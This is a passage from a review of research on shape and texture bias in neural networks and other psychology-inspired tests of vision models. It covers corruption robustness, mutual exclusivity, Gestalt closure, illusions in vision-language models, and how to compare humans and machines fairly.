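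Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network already has many of the features it needs to recognise blurred images and classify by shape, but gives them little weight, as the linear decoding results also suggested. They kept the network's filters fixed and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its feature maps. Retraining these numbers on blurred images raised accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining them on stylised images instead raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

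### Corruptions that damage shape

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested each type of image corruption separately. They trained two ResNet-50s on 64 categories of animals and 64 of artefacts. They replaced about half of the photographs with versions that showed mainly contours for one network, and with versions cut into shuffled tiles, which keep mainly texture, for the other.

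Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the shape network was right on 45.6% of images and the texture network on 41.3%. The shape network led by 9 to 13 points under noise, snow, frost and fog, much as the 2019 argument predicts. The texture network did better under all four kinds of blur and under elastic distortion, which bends the picture. Its lead was 0.3 points for defocus blur and 6.6 points for zoom blur. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that blurred and bent images may also be closer to the texture network's training images, so the cue each network relies on may not explain the whole difference.

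The best cue also depended on the type of object. When networks were trained and tested on contours or tiles alone, accuracy on corrupted images of artefacts was 34% with contours and 19% with tiles. For animals, tiles were slightly better, with 28% accuracy compared with 25% for contours.

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained ResNet-50s with 39 alterations to the training images. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and worse on a group of distortions that included noise and blur. The better results on style changes are partly built into the test, because one of the five sets in the style group consists of cue-conflict images, which are used to measure shape bias. The worse results on distortions contradict the original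 claim, although pooling noise with blur may hide cases in which shape bias helps.

### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Networks with different designs vary in many ways besides shape bias, so Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They used rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the networks on one score matches their order on another. Across all 48, shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on changed depictions, such as cartoons and sketches, and the correlation was moderate. This correlation is unsurprising, since a sketch lacks the object's natural texture.

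A few of their networks show why the shape-bias score predicts so little. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that changes each pixel by at most half a brightness step.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape-bias score (%) | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 18.4 |
| Modern recipe | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Heavy distortion of training images | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
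| Adversarial, weaker | 45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial, medium | 54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 65.3 |
| Adversarial, strongest | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 52.6 |

The modern training recipe lowered shape bias and improved every other measure. The third and fifth networks have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracy on corrupted images differs by 22 points. Among the adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial attacks peaked at a shape bias of around 50% and then declined.

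Adversarial training may increase shape bias and resistance to attack through the same mechanism. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) attributes the resistance partly to smoother filters, which block noise in individual pixels. Such filters would presumably also remove some fine texture.

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison beyond ResNet-50 to 43 networks, including transformers and vision-language models. It also found that higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness. For example, the convolutional network RegNetY had a higher cue-conflict score than ConvNeXt (46% vs. 35%) but lower average robustness to corruption (71% vs. 78%).

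A measure that rewards both cues predicted robustness better. If $Q_S$ is accuracy on images with the texture smoothed away, $Q_T$ accuracy on images with the shape broken up, and $Q_O$ accuracy on the originals, the measure is

$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}.$$

It has an advantage over the shape-bias score, because smoothing and breaking up an image are themselves forms of damage. Still, it fits the evidence that a network with two usable cues can rely on one when it loses the other.

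Some recent results link shape bias to robustness. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports significantly better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images after shape-based pretraining. *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) tracked CLIP through training and found that its texture bias fell as its accuracy rose ($r = -0.74$). But almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, and pretraining can alter much more than a network's preference for shape over texture.

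### Lemons, fur coats and skin lesions

For some tasks, a stronger shape bias could make a network ignore the most useful information. In the suppression experiments on medical images, which included skin lesions, removing colour hurt performance the most in nearly every collection. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the arguments for using shape in object recognition may not apply to detecting melanoma, a skin cancer.

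Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out the same problem with everyday objects in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*: a lemon and an orange are hard to tell apart without texture, and a lion and a tabby cat are hard to tell apart without shape. In one of their examples, a shape-biased network mistook a fur coat for a poncho, and a texture-biased network mistook the coat for an Egyptian cat.

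Their remedy is to train on both cues. A program combines the shape of one training photograph with the texture of another, and the label gives credit for both:

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1 - \gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}.$$

Training used $\gamma = 0.8$, so a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon counted as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network also trained on the unaltered photographs. This training raised the accuracy of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 78.6% to 79.8%, whereas training the ordinary network for twice as long gave 79.1%. It also reduced mean corruption error from 67.2 to 58.9.

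Qiu and colleagues built a network that can weight shape and texture differently for each image. It has three classifiers, one specialising in shape, one in texture and one in both, and a component that sets their weights. This component gave the texture classifier the most weight on blurred images, as it should. The network's average accuracy across their robustness tests was 57.2%, against 42.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But a version with three identical classifiers reached 55.7%, so specialisation accounts for little of the gain.

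### Cause or by-product

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the same kind of mixed images but with different labels, which also helps test whether shape bias itself makes networks more reliable. The table combines their results for sketches and materials (such as leather and glass) with Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements of the same networks.

| Label on the mixed images | Shape-bias score (%) | Corrupted (%) | Sketches (%) | Materials (%) |
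|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixed images | 21 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 74.6 |
| Texture | 20 | 41.8 | 24.3 | 79.2 |
| Shape | 28 | 47.6 | 27.9 | 73.3 |
| Both | 26 | 48.3 | 28.4 | 75.8 |

The mixed images improved accuracy on corrupted photographs when the labels followed shape wholly or mostly, but barely did so when the labels followed texture. With shape labels, the network had to give much the same answer despite a changed surface. This qualifies the conclusion of Mummadi and colleagues, since variety alone evidently isn't enough. The network also has to learn from the altered images which changes to ignore.

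Learning to ignore surface changes often increases shape bias, which would explain why shape bias and robustness often rise together. But the edge maps raised shape bias without making networks more robust, and the modern recipe improved robustness with no increase in shape bias. Removing the background texture from the test images raises the shape-bias score about as much as stylised training does, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

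A high shape-bias score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Better use of shape probably helps against corruptions that leave contours intact, such as noise and snow. But a developer who needs a network to work in snow will learn more from testing it on snowy photographs than from its shape-bias score.

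## Other psychology experiments run on networks, and what makes a comparison fair

Shape bias is one of several psychological findings that researchers have turned into tests for networks. Others include how children work out what a new word refers to and how people see a whole figure in separate fragments. In all of these tests, when a network answers differently from a person, the cause may be the network or the way the experimenter tested it.

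### A new word for a new thing

If a child who knows the word "cup" is shown a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and asked to "show me the dax," the child tends to pick the gadget. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity, the assumption that a thing with one name doesn't need another. The assumption can be wrong, since a Dalmatian is also a dog, but it rules out many possible meanings for a new word.

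Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested whether networks learn this assumption from data in which it always holds. They used no pictures. The network had 100 inputs for words and 100 outputs for objects, and each word went with exactly one object. After training on 90 of the pairs, it received the ten remaining words. It couldn't know which object each word meant, but it could have inferred that the answer was one of the ten objects without a name. The score is the total probability it gave to those ten, averaged over the new words:

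$$\text{ME} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{c \in U} p_c(x_i),$$

where $U$ is the set of unnamed objects and $p_c(x_i)$ is the probability of object $c$ given word $x_i$. A perfect learner scores 1, and a network that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.1.

None of the more than 400 networks learned the pattern, and nearly all ended up close to zero, so they had learned the opposite assumption. The usual training method explains why. If $L$ is the training error (the negative logarithm of the correct object's probability), its slope with respect to the score $z_c$ of object $c$ is

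$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct object and 0 for the others. For an object that is never the answer, the slope is always positive, so every training step pushes its score down.

Gandhi and Lake found a similar problem with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with some categories much more common than others, so that new categories kept appearing. After about 9,000 images, the network gave less than 5% probability to all the categories it had not yet seen combined, but more than 5% of images came from such categories until about 112,000 images had been shown.

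The word test differs importantly from the children's test in that a child can see the gadget, whereas the network has only outputs whose values training has lowered. Networks can also behave differently with other methods. *Deep daxes* (2020) reports mutual exclusivity in networks trained with a different error function, and in networks that choose an object by reasoning about the speaker, who would presumably have said "cup" if they had meant the cup.

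In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) rendered rooms containing a familiar toy and an invented object, asked vision-language models "Where is the dax?" and had them mark its location. A model's score is $(a-b)/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the probability that it marks the new object and $b$ the probability that it marks a familiar one, counting only cases where it can also find the familiar objects. The six models scored from −0.11 to 0.47, with an average of 0.09. With a second familiar toy in the room, the average fell to −0.37.

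Most of this drop, which Thai and colleagues interpret as a sharp decline in performance, comes from the scoring. A model that picks an object at random scores 0 with one familiar toy and $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.33$ with two, so the average was close to guessing both times. One model, Gemini 2.0, marked nothing in nearly 90% of cases, so its score is based on the few cases where it did respond and is weak evidence of how it interprets new words.

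### Triangles with gaps

Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people organise what they see into wholes, described a law of closure: people tend to see fragments that line up as one complete figure. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, looked for something similar in networks. They drew complete triangles ($c$), triangles with only the corners left ($a$), and versions in which each corner was rotated on the spot so that the sides no longer lined up ($d$). Their measure compares feature vectors $f$ by cosine similarity $s$:

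$$C = s\big(f(a), f(c)\big) - s\big(f(d), f(c)\big).$$

The measure is positive if the aligned corners are more like a complete triangle than the rotated corners are. The complete triangle always differed from the fragments in orientation and position, so overlapping pixels couldn't produce the effect.

In an Inception network trained on ImageNet, the measure of closure rose as the gaps shrank from 95% to 50% of each side. It stayed at zero in networks trained on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. An untrained network showed a weaker effect. The researchers conclude that closure need not be innate, because a suitable network can acquire it by learning to classify photographs.

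Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Closure*, repeated the test on nine convolutional networks. They confirmed the result for Inception and found clear effects in four others, including VGG-16, but none in ResNet-50. The effect was negligible for the Kanizsa triangle. This figure consists of three black discs with wedges cut out, and people see a white triangle in it that isn't there. Training may matter too. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports a response to the Kanizsa triangle in vision transformers that had learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs.

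The same group reached a more negative conclusion in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024). They trained a new final layer on complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides, then tested the networks on polygons with a gap in the middle of each side. Accuracy fell steeply when only 10% of each side was missing, which they took as evidence against closure.

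The two results are compatible. A triangle with gaps can resemble a whole triangle more than a jumble of corners does, and still be too different for a classifier that has to tell 11 sides from 12. The gaps also add loose line ends, which were absent from the classifier's training images. The similarity test has a weakness too, because rotated corners stick out beyond the triangle, and Zhang's group had to enlarge the pictures to fit them in. A network that responded only to how far the lines spread might therefore pass. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, found grouping effects for only some figures, and only in the last stage of processing.

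### Illusions and the wording of the question

An experimenter can ask a vision-language model how a figure looks, but the model's training data probably includes famous illusions and descriptions of what people see in them. Its answer may therefore reflect those descriptions rather than the picture itself. To separate the two explanations, Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Each illusion had a reversed version and a control version without the misleading elements.

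The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked which line is actually longer, or the equivalent for other illusions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When the question was which line looks longer, the illusory answers returned, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. With this wording, when Sonnet with thinking turned on named a side in a two-sided illusion, it matched the side people would choose 85% of the time. Reversing the figure generally reversed the answer, so the picture itself affected the answers.

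In the control pictures, the discs of the Kanizsa figure were turned outwards so that people see no triangle, but the models still reported one 90 to 100% of the time. They probably recognised the famous figure and gave the usual answer. Without these controls, their answers to the original figure would have suggested that they see the illusion as people do.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows or is able to do, and performance is how it behaves in a particular situation. Babies, for example, know that unsupported objects fall, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which one floats. But they drop toys because their motor control is poor, which can make them seem not to know this.

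Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer. One is to give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network classify a cat as a dog. People don't notice these changes, partly because the eye is less precise than a digital file. When researchers designed changes that worked even through a simulated retina, the altered photographs of cats began to look like dogs to people too.

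Another way to make a comparison fair is to give people the machine's limitations. Some networks label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the networks have to choose from a fixed list, and when people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

The last way to make a comparison fair is to adapt the task to people and networks separately. An earlier study had found that people's ability to recognise a small piece of a photograph drops abruptly below a critical size, while networks' accuracy falls gradually. But the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. With pieces selected by testing a network, the network's accuracy also dropped abruptly.

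That retest comes from Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. They advise researchers to isolate the property they want to compare, align the testing conditions, distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary, test whether the mechanism generalises, and avoid interpreting the results from a human point of view. To illustrate the last point, they trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, a task that seems to require following the whole outline. A BagNet, which uses only small image patches, also learned the task.

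A fair test can also confirm that people and networks differ. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance, and on one problem the best of them failed after a million examples, whereas people needed six. Funke and colleagues got a feedforward network to learn such judgements, so a special mechanism isn't strictly necessary, but Firestone points out that the method was inefficient.

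Firestone also applies the distinction to texture bias. Networks trained on stylised images classify by shape, so on this reading ImageNet networks could have done so too if their training had required it. This shows that the design can learn to classify by shape, but not that a network trained on ImageNet already has the ability. Linear decoding is better evidence because it leaves the network unchanged. Jarvers and Neumann also looked inside networks. In some designs, they found weak sensitivity to global shape in the middle layers, but later layers discarded it. Purely feedforward networks without shortcut connections showed none.

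### How children, adults and networks took the test

Researchers often say that children and adults go by shape while ImageNet networks go by texture. The evidence comes from quite different tests.

| | Children, dax test | Adults, cue-conflict test | Networks, cue-conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | New | Familiar, with another category's texture | Same as for adults |
| Instruction | A new name for one object | Click on the category you saw | None (training on labels sets the task) |
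| Viewing time | No set limit | A fraction of a second, then visual noise | One pass through the network |
| Possible answers | Yes or no, or a choice of objects | 16 icons | 1,000 labels, reduced to 16 |

The children's test measures how children extend a new name, while the cue-conflict test measures which of two familiar categories a network chooses. Ritter's group and Tartaglini and colleagues reduced this mismatch by giving networks new objects and a choice between two matches. The form of the answer affected the results much less than the texture in the background did, which comparing the procedures alone would not have shown.

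The instruction given to the children is harder to match, because comparing feature vectors gives the same result with or without a name. A vision-language model could take both the naming version of the children's test and the "goes with" version, in which the children's preference for shape weakened. Ideally, "neither" would be a possible answer. If the model chose shape equally often in both versions, it would not have reproduced the children's behaviour, even if its score in the naming version matched theirs.

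Testing infants avoids the problem of wording. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022), in *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, tested 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months and several computational models of vision with comparable procedures. A model based on an object's internal skeleton best described the infants' perception of global shape.

A fair comparison also requires checking how well people do the task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, people often can't name the textures in cue-conflict images.

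### Benchmarks or controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that it is a mistake to judge networks as models of human vision by benchmarks, as many researchers do. Benchmarks measure how well a network's output matches human answers or brain activity on a fixed set of images. The claim that deep networks are the best models of vision rests largely on their accuracy and on how well they predict human errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues argue that none of these measures tests a hypothesis about why a network and a person agree.

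Suppose part of the brain responds to the shapes of cats and cars, while a network responds to fur and metal. The network would predict the brain's response perfectly on ordinary photographs, because cat shapes come with fur and car shapes with metal. Testing both on a picture of a fur-covered car would reveal the difference. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge models by controlled experiments, which change one property at a time to test a hypothesis. They argue that deep networks explain almost none of the results psychologists have obtained from such experiments.

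The journal published 29 commentaries. In one of them, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reply that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so one network's failure counts only against that network. The wide range of shape-bias scores among differently trained ResNet-50s supports this view. But if some network can reproduce almost any behaviour, finding one that fits the data explains little. Researchers would have to say in advance which feature of the network's design or training should produce the result.

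Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena. Schrimpf and several co-authors complain that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without producing alternatives and avoid public benchmarking platforms. Schrimpf helped to develop one such platform, Brain-Score. Firestone had already pointed out that a small child would probably get a low behavioural score on it, despite having a human brain. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) is more critical of networks, arguing that their mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as they become larger and more accurate.

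In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that deep networks will be important in modelling vision and deny wanting to abandon them. But they maintain that a model should explain vision, not merely predict data.

The research on shape bias mostly supports Bowers and colleagues on method. Testing with images that separated the cues showed that networks and people weigh them differently, which accuracy on photographs had not revealed. A controlled experiment can still mislead if it changes more than the experimenter intended, as the texture-filled backgrounds did. A public benchmark can include controlled experiments, provided it reports the result for each condition and not only an overall score.

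### The same mistakes on the same images

If a network and a person use the same process, they should tend to find the same images difficult. Error consistency, which Geirhos's group used to compare networks with people in 2021, measures this after correcting for chance. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied a version of it to 45 models and 80 silhouettes that ten people had classified in Geirhos's original study. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model is right on image $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be the share of people who are right. With averages $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{p}$, the measure is

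$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - \bar{m}\bar{p} - (1-\bar{m})(1-\bar{p})}.$$

Suppose 90% of people recognise each of two images and 30% recognise each of two others. A model that gets only the two easy images right scores 0.6. A model that gets one easy and one hard image right has the same accuracy but scores 0.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, who averaged 72%. Only four of these were as consistent with people as people were with one another (0.489 on average), and the best was Claude Opus 4.6. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the same images are difficult for a model and for people.

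The comparison of accuracy is not quite fair by Firestone's standard, because people saw each silhouette only briefly, while 15 of the models used category averages calculated from other silhouettes in the same collection. The human standard for consistency is also loose. Consistency between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a low score doesn't prove that a model uses a different process.

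A high score also doesn't prove that people and the model use the same process. The measure records only whether each answer is right, so a person who mistakes a bear for a dog is counted as agreeing with a model that mistakes it for a truck. An image can also be difficult for more than one reason. A front view of a bear hides both the contours and the arrangement of its legs, so a system that relies on either could misclassify it. Separating these explanations requires changing the contours and the arrangement independently.

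### Are people the right standard for primate vision?

Researchers often compare networks with people to learn about the visual system that people share with other primates. This makes sense only if other primates give similar answers. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between two object categories in photographs, then tested them on images from Geirhos's study.

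When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right 80 to 89% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 14% for elephant shapes with chair textures. Guessing would give 50%, so the texture must have misled them. Other combinations had different effects. The pattern of confusions partly matched activity in the inferior temporal cortex, with a consistency of 0.36. Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques rely on shape less robustly than people do.

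If this holds for more animals, a network that follows texture could differ from people and still resemble macaques in that respect. But the 14% is for one combination, not an average, and the monkeys' training may have contributed to it. Like ImageNet networks, the monkeys had learned the categories from photographs in which shape and texture agreed. People have spent years handling objects and hearing their names before they take the test, so the difference between people and macaques may come from experience as much as from the visual system.
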